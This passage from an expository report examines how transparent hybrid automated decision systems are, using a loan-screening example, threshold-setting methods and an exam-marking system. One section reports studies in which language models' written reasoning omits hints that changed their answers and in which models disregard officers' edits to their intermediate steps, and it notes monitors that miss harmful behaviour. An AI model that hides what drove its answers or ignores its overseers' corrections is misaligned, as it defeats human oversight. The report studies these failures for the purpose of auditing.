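Liu acknowledges the study's limits. It used only eight networks per task, the coding used a single set of four ranges, and nobody tested the replay on different hardware. Liu chose the 70% requirement after a stricter one failed. The combined CartPole policy scored 206, against 164 for a comparison network, but Liu picked that network afterwards by its training score, and four of the eight networks reached the maximum of 500. An intact, replayable log also doesn't prove that the original recorder was honest.

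This is a single-author preprint on two small tasks, and the 51.4% comes from one pair of networks, so it is weak evidence of how often other systems would disagree. But one counterexample is enough to show that similar rules don't guarantee similar behaviour. The study also shows why an exact record does not explain a decision. For any CartPole step, an examiner can check which way the network pushed the cart and what happened next without learning why it pushed that way.

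### Hidden activations

A neural network's activations are also intermediate values. Each CartPole network computes 128 of them per decision, one for each hidden unit, and its developer can record, replay and overwrite them. Changing one may change the action. In principle, these activations could meet all four criteria.

Observing a value is useful to a person only if the value also has a correct name. The internal values of neural networks have no agreed meaning, so a person who suspects an error doesn't know which value to replace or what to put in its place. Pan and Zhang cite evidence that image networks trained without special constraints learn some patterns that don't correspond to anything a person would recognise. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) notes that the effects of changing a language model's internal values are hard to map onto steps that a doctor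 or teacher could correct.

### Written reasoning and the computation behind an answer

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, in what researchers call a chain of thought. Its words do have agreed meanings. The model also uses this text as input when it produces the answer, so the text can be a real intermediate value. However, the model still has the original question as input and may take the answer straight from there. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the two routes:

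- question → reasoning → answer
- question → answer

The reasoning is a faithful record only if the information behind the answer takes the route through the text. The paper sets three conditions for this, which are easy to apply to the loan screen:

- Sufficiency: the reasoning determines the rating.
- Completeness: the reasoning includes everything in the letter that affected the rating.
- Necessity: changing the reasoning changes the rating.

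A model that gives higher ratings to employees of famous companies but writes only about their contracts would fail on completeness.

*Position* (2026) describes tests that check a model's written reasoning by changing whatever it presents as decisive and seeing whether the answer changes accordingly. If the reasoning gives a permanent contract as the deciding factor in a rating, the tester changes the contract to fixed-term, and the rating should fall. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) instead compares the text with the model's internal states as the reasoning proceeds. It reports that signs of unfaithfulness lie in how content moves through the network's layers, not in any single layer. This method needs access to the internal states, which a lender that rents a model usually won't have.

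### Experiments with hints

Most figures on faithfulness come from experiments with hints. Researchers give a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. If the answer changes to match the hint, they check whether the reasoning mentions it. Chen and colleagues ran this test in 2025 with six types of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hints that had influenced its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time.

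*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 models with publicly available weights. The models answered 498 questions with and without the same six types of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs.

| Result | Rate of acknowledgement |
|---|---|
| Lowest model, Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% |
| Highest model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% |
| Hints that appeal to consistency, all models | 35.5% |
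| Hints that suggest the user's or an expert's view, all models | 53.9% |

The model's family and training method predicted the rate better than its size did. Young also searched for keywords and found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. Keyword searches are crude, but the size of the gap suggests that a lender who stores only the final answer will lose much of the evidence.

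These rates depend heavily on who or what judges the cases. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Young's figures therefore can't be compared directly with those from 2025 to show that models have become more faithful. Exam questions with planted hints are also unlike most real decisions. Still, even the best model didn't mention the hint in about one in ten of the cases where the hint had changed its answer.

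### Which written steps change the answer

Reasoning that mentions every influence can still mislead a reader about which steps mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured this for small Qwen3 models on 180 maths problems. They cut each response into steps, generated 50 new continuations from each point, and counted how many reached the model's original answer. The importance of a step is

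share reaching the answer with the step − share reaching it without the step

In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and later that it might have misplaced point A. The first remark made no difference, while the second raised the share from about 52% to 94%, an importance of 0.42, even though the two remarks look equally important.

Steps that made a clear difference were fairly rare. Other language models, asked to pick them out from the text, did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of what was achievable. Du and colleagues then trained a model to find them, which did well on responses with wrong answers but much less well on those with right ones. Someone reading the reasoning behind a correct answer may easily misjudge which step was decisive.

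However, a low score doesn't prove that the model ignored a step. If the model would nearly always have written something equivalent, removing the step changes little, even though the answer depends on the step's content.

Written reasoning tends to be more informative when the task requires it. Nearly every response to the hardest competition problems had at least one step that mattered, but fewer responses to easier problems did. Rating a short letter from a loan applicant is easy for a language model, so its written reasoning may well only comment on a rating it would have given anyway.

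### Editing a step and seeing what follows

To test replacement directly, Somov and colleagues asked 12 models to fill in a structured intermediate result, such as a checklist, and then give a decision. In each task, a fixed rule determines the decision from the structure. In one task, the model marks a chemistry answer against a list of true-or-false items and adds up the points. The researchers then changed some of the items and asked for the decision again.

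The table gives averages over the 12 models. The last column counts a case only if the model's decision followed from its own structure and then from the edited one.

| Task | Decision follows from the model's own structure | Also follows after an edit |
|---|---|---|
| Marking chemistry answers | 63% | 46% |
| Checking facts with sub-questions | 70% | 46% |
| Checking statements against a table | 29% | 22% |
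| Tracing a computer program | 46% | 23% |

The largest model had the widest gap on program tracing, where it fell from 74% to 16%. It probably disregarded the edited trace because it could work out the result from the program. Models were also more likely to follow an edit that introduced a mistake than one that corrected a mistake, which is the opposite of what a supervisor needs.

The lender has promised its officers that they can overrule a step, so its model has to follow their edits even when the edited checklist contradicts the evidence. Ignoring such a checklist may be reasonable for a model working alone. Telling the models that the edited structure took priority had mixed results. For one model, it raised the score on chemistry marking from 52% to 63% but lowered the score on fact checking from 31% to 21%. Training a model to follow edits helped more on some tasks but left fact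 checking almost unchanged at 29%.

Replacing the models' last step with an ordinary program worked best. When the models passed their structure to a program that computed the decision, the gap fell below three percentage points in most cases. Two of the smallest models still had gaps of 18 and 26 points on chemistry marking, partly because they had trouble passing on the list correctly.

The experiment used openly available models with their built-in reasoning mode switched off or absent, so larger systems may behave differently. It also needed tasks with a known rule for deriving the decision from the structure. A designer can often create such a rule, and the replacement then takes effect by design, without depending on a model to follow it.

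### Proposed disclosures on written reasoning

A company that buys a language model can rarely run all these tests, so it depends on what the developer publishes. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, propose five things that developers should report. They also rated what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already disclose, and the three companies' ratings matched on every item.

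| Disclosure | Question | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Outside access to the reasoning, with details of the model's architecture | Does the model still reason in text, and does it need to? | Partial |
| Naturalness | How easily can a person read the text, on a scale from 0 to 4? | Partial |
| Faithfulness | Does the text match the computation? | Partial |
| Detection | How much harmful behaviour does a monitor miss? | Partial |
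| Uplift | How much better does a monitor do with the text than with actions alone? | Full |

Davies and Bearman want several tests of faithfulness because each catches a different failure. Hints expose reasoning that justifies an answer after the fact. Altering the text shows whether the answer depends on it. Rewording the text without changing its meaning shows whether the exact wording carries extra information, as a leaky concept value does. A single overall score could hide a failure on any one test.

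They designed the list for monitoring dangerous behaviour, so detection and uplift matter less to a lender than the other three. The selection also rests on the judgement of a few people, who scored 21 candidates and consulted about ten outside researchers. The faithfulness tests would still help anyone who wants to file a model's reasoning as the record of a decision. Such reasoning is now a useful but incomplete record, and all three developers reported in 2026 that it had become harder to rely on in their newest models.

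### What to store for the loan screen

In the loan screen, r, h and S can meet all four criteria if the lender stores them. The value e can also meet them if the system replays from the stored number. The path from the letter to e does not meet all four, whatever reasoning the model writes, so the employment stability component is "partly met".

The formula for e proposed earlier would help here because the model would supply only the contract type and the months in the job. Suppose the applicant has a permanent contract and the model misreads "six months" as sixteen. Then e = 0.5 + 0.5 × 16/24 = 0.83, S is about 61.7, and the screen approves the loan. An officer who compares the stored number of months with the letter can replace 16 with 6. The formula then gives e = 0.625 and S = 57.5, and the case goes to a person. The officer can make this correction without knowing why the model misread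 the letter.

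## Explicit thresholds: finding every cut-off and the reason for its value

The loan officer's correction, which lowered S from 61.7 to 57.5, changed the outcome only because approval starts at 60. The misreading would have made no difference if the threshold were 57, which both scores exceed, or 62, which neither reaches. The outcome depended on the threshold as much as on the applicant's records, and nobody has yet given a reason for setting it at 60.

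| Criterion | Test | How the loan screen could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Located | Search the code, vary each input in small steps, and compare the jumps with the list of thresholds | The list has 60 and 45 but omits a rule that rejects letters more than 90 days old |
| Fully stated, with value, unit and treatment of ties | Ask for the outcome of a case exactly on the line | The policy says "over 60" and the code says "60 or more" |
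| Origin documented | Ask who chose the value, when and on what grounds | Nobody remembers why the line is at 60 |
| Changes logged | Pick a past case and find the value in force that day | The lender moved the line from 62 to 60 and kept no date |

Units can cause trouble even for a plain number between 0 and 1. Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, audited two models, Laya and Jev, that receive a question with a list of options and return a probability for each option. Both also return a number called confidence, but they calculate it differently. Laya's depends on how evenly the probability is spread over the options. Jev rescales the highest probability so that pure guessing gives 0:

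confidence = (k × highest probability − 1) / (k − 1)

Here k is the number of options. If the highest probability is 0.9, Jev's confidence is 0.8 with two options and 0.875 with five. A rule that acts on a confidence of 0.85 or more would therefore act with five options but not with two. With three or more options, there is no fixed conversion between Laya's confidence and the highest probability, so a developer who swaps one model for the other can't simply keep the old threshold.

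### Cut-offs that nobody listed

Many cut-offs never appear in a policy document because nobody thought of them as thresholds. The examples below are invented.

| Where the cut-off sits | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Binned inputs | A program stores age as under 25, 25 to 49, or 50 and over | A birthday can change the decision |
| Default classification | Software labels a case positive if its probability exceeds 0.5 | Nobody chose the line |
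| Highest-scoring class | Three options score 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31, and the first wins | An option can win with little more than a third of the probability |
| Rounding | A program counts only whole months | Up to a month of history disappears |
| Time limits | A lender ignores missed payments more than six years old | One day can erase a missed payment |
| Filters before the model | A website turns away anyone who asks for more than 20,000 | These people get no score and may leave no record |

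Rounding could decide the case of the applicant with S = 59, who would reach 60 with 13 months since the last missed payment. Suppose the applicant applies after 12 months and 29 days. If the program ignores partial months, S stays at 59 and a human reviewer handles the case. If it counts days, S is about 60.2 and the screen approves the loan.

Brom notes that one version of Laya reads at most 1,024 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and drops any text beyond that cut-off without warning. If a lender used it to rate long letters, the rating might not reflect a permanent contract that an applicant mentioned in the last paragraph.

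An examiner can search hand-written code for comparison signs, rounding functions and date calculations. Searching won't work on a learned component, so the examiner has to vary its inputs. For the loan screen, the examiner could submit letters that differ only in the number of months in the job, from 1 to 36, several times each. A jump in e between 11 and 12 months would suggest that the language model treats a full year as special. The result would hold only for letters similar to the ones tested.

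### Where the value came from

A threshold may come from a law, a policy, a cost calculation, a fit to data or a software default. The examiner needs different evidence for each, such as the section of the statute or the name of the manager who set the policy.

Default thresholds are the easiest to overlook. In the machine learning library scikit-learn, the standard prediction function labels a case positive if its predicted probability is greater than 0.5. The library's guide *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction* calls such rules "most certainly not ideal for most use cases" and gives an insurance example in which the best threshold is about 0.02. The library also has a tool that tunes the threshold, but it maximises a measure called balanced accuracy unless the developer chooses another goal, so even a tuned threshold can depend on a default setting.

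For a fitted threshold, the record should cover the data, the goal and the rule for ties. *CrisisFake* (2026), a study of software that detects AI-generated posts about disasters, is a good example. It derives three thresholds from the same scores. One maximises the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. The other two catch as many AI-generated posts as possible while keeping the false-positive rate within 5% and 1% respectively. The study specifies that a score equal to the threshold counts as positive and explains how it chooses between thresholds that perform equally well.

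A fitted threshold also implies a judgement about the relative harm of false positives and false negatives, even if nobody discussed it. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) compares possible thresholds for ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant.

| Basis for the threshold | Threshold | Malignant tumours above it | Benign tumours below it |
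|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated costs of each outcome | 6% | 98% | 61% |
| Fewest errors in the data | 31% | 88% | 85% |
| Share of malignant tumours in the data | 41% | 83% | 88% |
| Even odds | 50% | 76% | 90% |

Counting errors, as in the second row, treats a missed cancer as no worse than an unnecessary operation, even though the method looks neutral. Raising the threshold from 6% to 31% would miss ten more of every 100 cancers. Wynants and colleagues also warn that another sample from the same population could produce a different threshold.

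Brom's results show how unreliable a fitted threshold can be. He chose thresholds above which a model was supposed to reach a target accuracy. When he set them from the accuracy observed in the calibration sample, the model fell short of the target in 147 of 190 evaluations. When he used Learn then Test, a method that adds a statistical safety margin, the model met the target in all 190. Brom classes this comparison as exploratory, and in a later check on new items, methods with a safety margin still missed the target in two of six cases.

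The record should also name the action a threshold is for. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a model that predicts deaths in neurological intensive care. Nearly 70% of the patients it classified as high risk survived to discharge. The paper therefore calls its threshold descriptive and warns against using it to limit treatment, and a hospital that copied the number without this warning could do serious harm.

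### Calculating a threshold from costs

Suppose a lender has a model that estimates p, the probability that an applicant will default. If default is the positive class, a false positive means declining someone who would have repaid, at a cost of C_FP. A false negative means approving someone who defaults, at a cost of C_FN. For an applicant with probability p, the expected costs are

declining: (1 − p) × C_FP

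approving: p × C_FN

The two are equal when p reaches

t = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If declining an applicant who would repay costs a lender 1, and approving one who defaults costs it 4, declining is cheaper when the probability of default, p, is above t = 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2. An applicant with p = 0.3 will probably repay, but the lender declines because declining costs 0.7 on average and approving costs 1.2. Elkan (2001) points out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that either choice is optimal when p is exactly t, so the lender still has to write down which one the program makes.

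The threshold depends only on the ratio of the costs, and it varies greatly with that ratio. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) uses the same formula to decide whether a donated kidney should stay in the normal allocation sequence. It sets the cost of a false positive at 1 and varies the cost of a false negative from 0.1 to 9, which gives thresholds from 0.91 down to 0.1. Anyone who wants to dispute such a threshold should start with the costs.

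The short formula assumes that correct decisions cost nothing. In the ovarian example, Wynants and colleagues measure costs as the percentage of patients who die or suffer severe harm. They estimate 5 for a false positive, 95 for a false negative and 15 for a true positive, because some patients do badly even when doctors find the cancer early. They subtract the last figure in the denominator:

t = 5 / (5 + 95 − 15) = 0.06

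A screen that can refer cases to a person needs two thresholds. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) treats manual review as a third option with a fixed cost, here called R. Approving is cheapest up to p = R / C_FN, and declining is cheapest from p = 1 − R / C_FP. With C_FP = 1, C_FN = 4 and R = 0.4, the lender approves up to 0.1, declines from 0.6 and refers everyone in between. If R rises to 0.8, both thresholds move to 0.2 and referral is no longer worthwhile. The calculation assumes reviewers never make mistakes, so it overstates the benefit of referral.

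Costs may also differ from case to case. In Elkan's example of card payments, refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 and refusing a legitimate one costs $20. Approving a legitimate payment earns 2% of its value, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. The company should therefore refuse a payment of $100 if the probability of fraud is at least 0.15, but a payment of $1,000 if it is at least 0.04. No single number could describe this rule, but it can still count as explicit if the company writes down the formula, because anyone can then calculate the threshold for a given payment.

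### Why the formula needs calibrated probabilities

The formula works only if the model that produces p is calibrated, meaning that about 20% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 0.2 turn out positive, and likewise for every other value. Calibration is a property of groups, and Brom stresses that it guarantees nothing about any single decision.

Suppose a model gives each of 100 applicants a default probability of 0.15, but 30 of them would default. The estimate is below 0.2, so the lender approves them all, and the defaults cost 30 × 4 = 120. Declining all 100 would have cost only 70 × 1 = 70. The lender used the correct formula but lost an extra 50 because the probabilities were wrong.

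*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) analyses two repairs. The lender can correct the probabilities, so that 0.15 becomes 0.30, and keep the threshold at 0.2. Or it can keep the probabilities and move the threshold to the raw value at which 20% of applicants actually default, which might be 0.10. Both repairs give the same decisions as long as the actual default rate rises with the model's estimate.

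The first repair, correcting the probabilities, is better for transparency. A reader who saw a threshold of 0.10 would infer from the formula that a default costs nine times as much as a wrongly declined loan, when the lender had used a ratio of four. Correcting the probabilities also makes later changes easier. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) observes that a model needs to be calibrated only at the threshold unless the costs, and therefore the threshold, may change.

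Neither repair helps if the model gives the same estimate to people with different risks. Suppose a calibrated estimate of 0.15 covers 50 applicants with a true risk of 0.05 and 50 with a true risk of 0.25. At a threshold of 0.2, the lender should decline the second group, but no threshold on this estimate can separate the two. Perez-Lebel and colleagues call this problem grouping loss. Fixing it takes more information about each case or a better model.

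The loan screen's S is not a probability, so its lines at 60 and 45 can't come directly from the formula. The lender could check what share of past borrowers defaulted at each score. If 20% of those with scores around 60 defaulted, 60 would be the right place for a single line between approving and declining when the costs are 1 and 4. There would be less evidence below 60, because it would come only from loans that staff approved after a referral. The screen's action component is currently "partly met" for explicit thresholds, because both lines have a value and a tie rule but neither has a documented origin.

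### How learned components hide and move cut-offs

A rule can look explicit while its numbers sit in a dataset. Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026), in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, add short rules to learned controllers to correct their worst mistakes. One controller, Park, assigns jobs to servers and sometimes sent small jobs to a slow server while fast ones stood idle. A rule flags this risk if four conditions hold:

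- The job's size is at most p25.
- The load on slow server 1 exceeds the load on the least busy server by more than p25.
- The load on fast server 9 would be at most p25 after it took the job.
- The unevenness of load across the servers is greater than p25.

Here p25 is the 25th percentile of each quantity during normal traffic, so its four mentions refer to four different numbers. Applying the rule requires a table of those numbers. The percentiles are still useful, because "smaller than about three quarters of normal jobs" is more informative than a size in kilobytes. The record should therefore contain both the percentiles and their values.

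In its first round, the protection closed between 79% and 85% of the gap between the controllers and the best conventional methods in the worst scenarios. But the software relearns its rules from scratch in each round, so boundaries may tighten or relax. If an operator also recalculated the percentiles from new traffic, a rule with the same wording could apply to different jobs. Another cut-off, which influences every rule but isn't written in any of them, sets how large a performance gap must be before the software treats a past state as risky.

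Transforming a variable can make a threshold hard to understand even in a simple model. In *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning*, Bearth, Lechner and colleagues (2025) distinguish model interpretability, which concerns a model's structure, from variable interpretability, which concerns whether people understand its variables. They built small decision trees that assign unemployed people in Switzerland to training programmes by age, past earnings and whether they have a degree. To make assignments depend less on gender and nationality, they replaced each value with the person's relative position within a group, such as Swiss women. A branch that tests whether past earnings are below 0.33 on this scale is easy to follow, but few people could say how much money 0.33 represents.

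The solution is to convert each threshold back to the original units, separately for each group. The converted tree shows that different groups face different cut-offs, which the single value of 0.33 had concealed. It also needs an unusual tie rule. If many people fall exactly on a cut-off, the tree might send 80% of them one way and 20% the other by random draw. Two people with identical records can then end up in different programmes, so decisions can be replayed only if the system stores each draw.

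The effect of a cut-off can also change when nobody edits it. Suppose the lender installs a new language model that raises every e by 0.1. Every S then rises by 2, so the approval line of 60 has the same effect as a line of 58 did before. The applicant who scored 59 now scores 61 and gets the loan, although the threshold log shows no change.

To detect such a shift, the lender can run both models on the same past letters and count how many applicants would get a different action. If the rise is uniform, moving the lines up by two points restores the old decisions, though it can't be quite uniform because an applicant whose e was already 0.95 can gain only 0.05. If the new model gives higher ratings only to well-written letters, no single new line will restore the old decisions. The threshold log should include every change of model, with an estimate of where the old line now falls.

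A change in the cases can have a similar effect even if the model stays the same. Brom used English text to set a threshold for Jev that promised 95% accuracy for decisions above it. The same threshold achieved that accuracy in only 8 of 51 other language versions. Thresholds set on clean text also fell short of their promised accuracy when the text contained ordinary typing errors. When a model's performance declined over time, rechecking the threshold at regular intervals maintained the promised accuracy more often than the alternatives he tried.

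### Are fixed public cut-offs fair near the line?

For the applicant with S = 59, a rise in e from 0.70 to 0.75 changes the outcome from referral to approval, and the language model may return either value for the same letter. If e varies by 0.05 in either direction across repeated runs, S varies by one point, so applicants with typical scores between 59 and 61 could get either outcome. The lender can count the applicants in that band and publish the number beside the threshold.

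Fixed cut-offs ensure that everyone with the same score gets the same treatment, and they let staff act quickly. If a cut-off is public, applicants can also check the decision and see how far they fell short. One objection is that nearly identical people just either side of the cut-off get different outcomes.

Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) give evidence in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* that such cut-offs can be dangerous. They modelled the risk of death among hospital patients and searched for places where it jumped or unexpectedly fell. In one set of intensive care records, risk rose with creatinine, a marker of kidney trouble, up to 3.5 mg/dL and then declined. Two common severity scores have a cut-off at exactly that value. Patients with worse kidney function seemed to do better than those with moderately poor function, probably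 because they got more intensive treatment. Use of continuous dialysis did increase where the risk fell.

The data are observational, and the model could adjust only for risks that the hospital recorded. The pattern matches the team's simulations of treatment by threshold. This doesn't prove the cause, but it is good evidence that a badly placed round-number cut-off can leave people just short of it without help they need. Some of the jumps shrank over three decades of records, including those at ages 50, 55 and 60, but the one at 80 remained.

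This argument applies to abrupt or badly placed cut-offs, whether or not they are public. A secret cut-off at 3.5 would do the same harm and be harder for outsiders to find. A lender can make a cut-off less abrupt by referring borderline cases to a person, as the loan screen does below 60, or by varying the interest rate gradually with the score. Wynants and colleagues similarly recommend giving patients the risk estimate itself when there is time to discuss it.

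A more direct objection to publishing a cut-off is that people who know it can game it. How much this matters depends on what they have to change to reach it. A lender should welcome an applicant who reaches 60 by paying off debt, because that makes them a safer borrower, but having a chatbot polish the letter can raise the score without reducing the risk. Keeping the cut-off secret is also weak protection, because someone who knows the formula and can submit test applications with any score from 0 to 100 can find a whole-number cut-off in at most seven attempts by halving the range each time.

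For the loan screen, the lender would do better to publish both lines and stop giving points for anything applicants can easily fake, starting with the style of the letter. The lender can then check its own records for gaming. If applicants are adjusting their answers to reach the line, scores will cluster at 60 and just above it, with a gap at 58 and 59. Loans in that cluster may also default more often than loans with slightly higher scores.

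## Reaching a verdict on a hybrid system

Writing down why approval starts at 60 would improve one cell of the loan screen's component table. The full table below assumes that the lender stores r, h, e and S for every case.

| Component | Named components | Known formulas | Observable intermediates | Explicit thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio | Met | Partly met: no value when income is zero | Met | Met |
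| History | Partly met: covers only the last missed payment | Partly met: no value for people who have never missed one | Met | Partly met: no rule for part months |
| Employment stability | Not met: no definition | Not met: nobody can work it out by hand | Partly met: replay works only from the stored e | Not met: any jumps are inside the language model |
| Score | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| Action | Met | Met | Met | Partly met: no reason on record for 60 or 45 |

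### Why an average misleads

The clear arithmetic behind S doesn't make up for the obscurity of e, because an applicant who wants to know why a letter got 0.4 learns nothing from the addition that came afterwards. A lender would wrongly suggest that it does by giving 2 points for each "met", 1 for "partly met" and 0 for "not met", and reporting that the screen earned 28 points out of 40, or 70%.

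The lender could also easily inflate the percentage without changing the screen. If it listed the score as four components, three multiplications and a sum, each would meet every property and the total would rise to 52 out of 64, or 81%.

Within a single component, doing well on one property doesn't make up for failing another. Liu's networks had perfect logs, but nobody could tell from those logs why a network pushed the cart left.

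A more useful verdict includes the weakest component on the path to a decision, meaning the components whose outputs feed into it, and the number of decisions that component could have changed. On the loan screen, every application passes through employment stability, which has the lowest mark in every column. Counting the decisions it could have changed takes some arithmetic.

### How far e can change the outcome

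Call the hand-written part of the score F:

F = 50(1 − r) + 30h

S = F + 20e

Since e runs from 0 to 1, S must lie between F and F + 20. An examiner can therefore work out which outcomes are possible for an applicant before anyone runs the language model. The last column gives invented counts for 1,000 past applicants.

| F | Possible outcomes | Applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 60 or more | Approve | 380 |
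| From 45 to below 60 | Refer or approve | 290 |
| From 40 to below 45 | Decline, refer or approve | 70 |
| From 25 to below 40 | Decline or refer | 160 |
| Below 25 | Decline | 100 |

The applicant who scored 59 has F = 45, so the letter could have led to approval but not to a decline. The letter matters much more for an applicant with F = 42, whom the screen declines if e is below 0.15, approves if e is at least 0.9, and refers otherwise.

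In this example, e could affect at most 520 of the 1,000 outcomes, because the other 480 would be the same whatever its value. The actual number may be lower, since real ratings may rarely come near 0 or 1. To estimate it, the lender can replace each stored e with a value calculated from employment records and count the outcomes that change.

All this depends on e staying between 0 and 1. If the language model returned 7 instead of 0.7, it would add 140 points to the score instead of 14. The program could lower any value above 1 to 1, but this applicant would still get six points too many. Rejecting the value and sending the case to a person would be safer.

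The verdict on the loan screen could then read: "For 480 of 1,000 applicants, the outcome follows from two hand-written quantities that anyone can recompute. For the other 520, it can depend on a language model's rating that has no definition and no usable formula. The hand-written components have five smaller gaps, listed in the table."

### AnalyticScore: principles and design

AnalyticScore is a hybrid system that marks exam answers of one to five sentences. Kim, Hardy and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Interpretability from the Ground Up* because automated marking lacked a readable system that worked well enough for large exams. In a 2023 US government competition to score open-ended maths answers, several entries came close to human accuracy, but none met the criteria for interpretability.

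They derived four principles from what three groups need from an explanation: test takers, test developers and the people who rely on the results.

| Principle | Requirement | Closest of the four properties |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Explanations describe the computation that produced the score | None alone, since it concerns explanations |
| Grounded | The first features that the system computes are identifiable elements of the student's work and the task | Named components |
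| Traceable | The system consists of well-defined reasoning steps with specified inputs | Known formulas |
| Interchangeable | A person can carry out any step in the system's place | Observable intermediates |

Under the last principle, a person must be able to do the step as well as overwrite its value. None of the principles covers thresholds. Kim and colleagues took the needs from published work on assessment and have not yet checked them with students or schools.

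The system works in three phases:

1. A language model reads a sample of students' answers to a question and lists 15 short statements that many of them make, such as "Pythons are generalists". Test developers can review and edit the list.
2. A language model compares each new answer with each statement. It returns 2 for a direct paraphrase, 1 for a partial paraphrase and 0 for neither.
3. A fitted formula gives each label a weight, adds up the weights and compares the total with fitted boundaries.

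The total, which the paper calls an evidence value, is

η = w₁(label₁) + w₂(label₂) + … + w₁₅(label₁₅)

and the answer gets score j if

θⱼ ≤ η < θⱼ₊₁

where the θs are the boundaries. Both weights and boundaries come from ordinal logistic regression, a standard method for predicting ordered categories, fitted to answers that people had already scored.

One question in the dataset asks how pandas and koalas are similar and how both differ from pythons. Here is a cut-down version of its formula with three statements and invented weights.

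| Statement | Neither (0) | Partial (1) | Direct (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythons are generalists | −0.4 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Pandas and koalas are specialists | −0.5 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Pythons are dangerous | 0.1 | 0.0 | −0.2 |

Suppose the boundaries are 0 and 1.5, so an answer gets one point if η is at least 0 and two points if η is at least 1.5. An answer with the labels 2, 1 and 0 has η = 1.1 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 1.6 and gets two points. If a teacher decides that the answer never says pandas and koalas are specialists, the middle label becomes 0. The teacher can then calculate in seconds that η = 1.1 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.7, so the answer gets one point.

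### How well the labels match human judgement

The labelling step is the hard part to judge, because everything after it is simple addition. To test it, Kim and colleagues gave seven people the same instructions as the language model, asked them to label 50 pairs of answers and statements in each of three subject areas, and took the majority vote as the human label.

They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. The table compares three labelling models, including a small, cheap Llama model that they trained to imitate o4-mini.

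| Subject area | Small Llama model | GPT-4.1-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Reading, informational texts | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Reading, literature | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

The Llama model's results are good overall, but it does much worse on partial paraphrases, with F1 scores between about 0.17 and 0.26 depending on the area. The overall results obscure this because people chose "neither" for an estimated 70% to 86% of all pairs, and the model handles those well. Its weakness on partial paraphrases is a serious problem for answers like the one above, where the partial label decided the score.

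It's also odd that the Llama model agreed with people on literature far better than the model it learned from did. With only 50 pairs per area, some of these differences may be due to chance.

AnalyticScore's final scores had an average kappa of 0.72 against human scores, compared with 0.78 for the best opaque system and 0.88 between human scorers. The gap to the opaque system averages 0.06, with 0.04 in science, 0.08 for informational texts and 0.09 for literature. On one reading question, AnalyticScore had a kappa of 0.59, compared with 0.77 for the best opaque system.

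### The verdict on AnalyticScore

| Component | Named components | Known formulas | Observable intermediates | Explicit thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling model | Partly met: "partial paraphrase" is unreliable | Not met | Partly met: people can read and replace labels, but a rerun may give different ones | Not met: only words separate "partial" from "direct" |
| Evidence sum | Met | Met | Met | Met |
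| Score boundaries | Met | Met | Met | Met |

This table omits the model that writes the statements because it runs only once, before any answers are marked. It still belongs in the inventory because its statements are the proposed criteria for what counts as evidence. Kim and colleagues had no access to the decisions behind the exam questions, so they couldn't check whether the statements cover what the questions were meant to test.

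The labelling model is the weakest component, and every score depends on it. The formula has no equivalent of F in the loan screen, where hand-written quantities alone settle many cases. An exam board could instead calculate how many labels would have to change before a student's score changed, which is only one in the pandas example.

Even so, the labels are much more transparent than the loan screen's e. Each has a written definition, and a teacher can check a label by reading one statement and a short answer. The volunteers took 2.5 to 3.5 hours to label 150 pairs, or roughly a minute per pair. Labelling all 15 statements for one answer would take 15 to 20 minutes, which is realistic for an appeal but not for every student.

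The explanation is faithful from the labels onwards because it shows the actual labels, weights and boundaries. It doesn't explain why the model assigned each label. The labelling model writes some reasoning first, but AnalyticScore sensibly discards it.

### Checking hand-written safeguards

Designers often put a hand-written safeguard around a learned component. The safeguard may be rated "met" in every column and still be wrong. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati, 2026) shows this for systems that decide who may do what with an organisation's records.

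In one hybrid design, a learned model proposes whether to grant each request, and a small program called a shield then refuses any request on a hand-written deny list. If the shield's code works and its inputs are correct, it refuses everything on the list, whatever the model proposes. It passes on the model's decision in all other cases, so it can't stop the model from wrongly granting a request that the list omits.

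People usually write such a list by reading the organisation's policy. In one policy, one rule says that only the sales department can view invoices, and another lets auditors read them. A reader might use the first rule to add a rule that refuses everyone outside sales, which would lock the auditors out.

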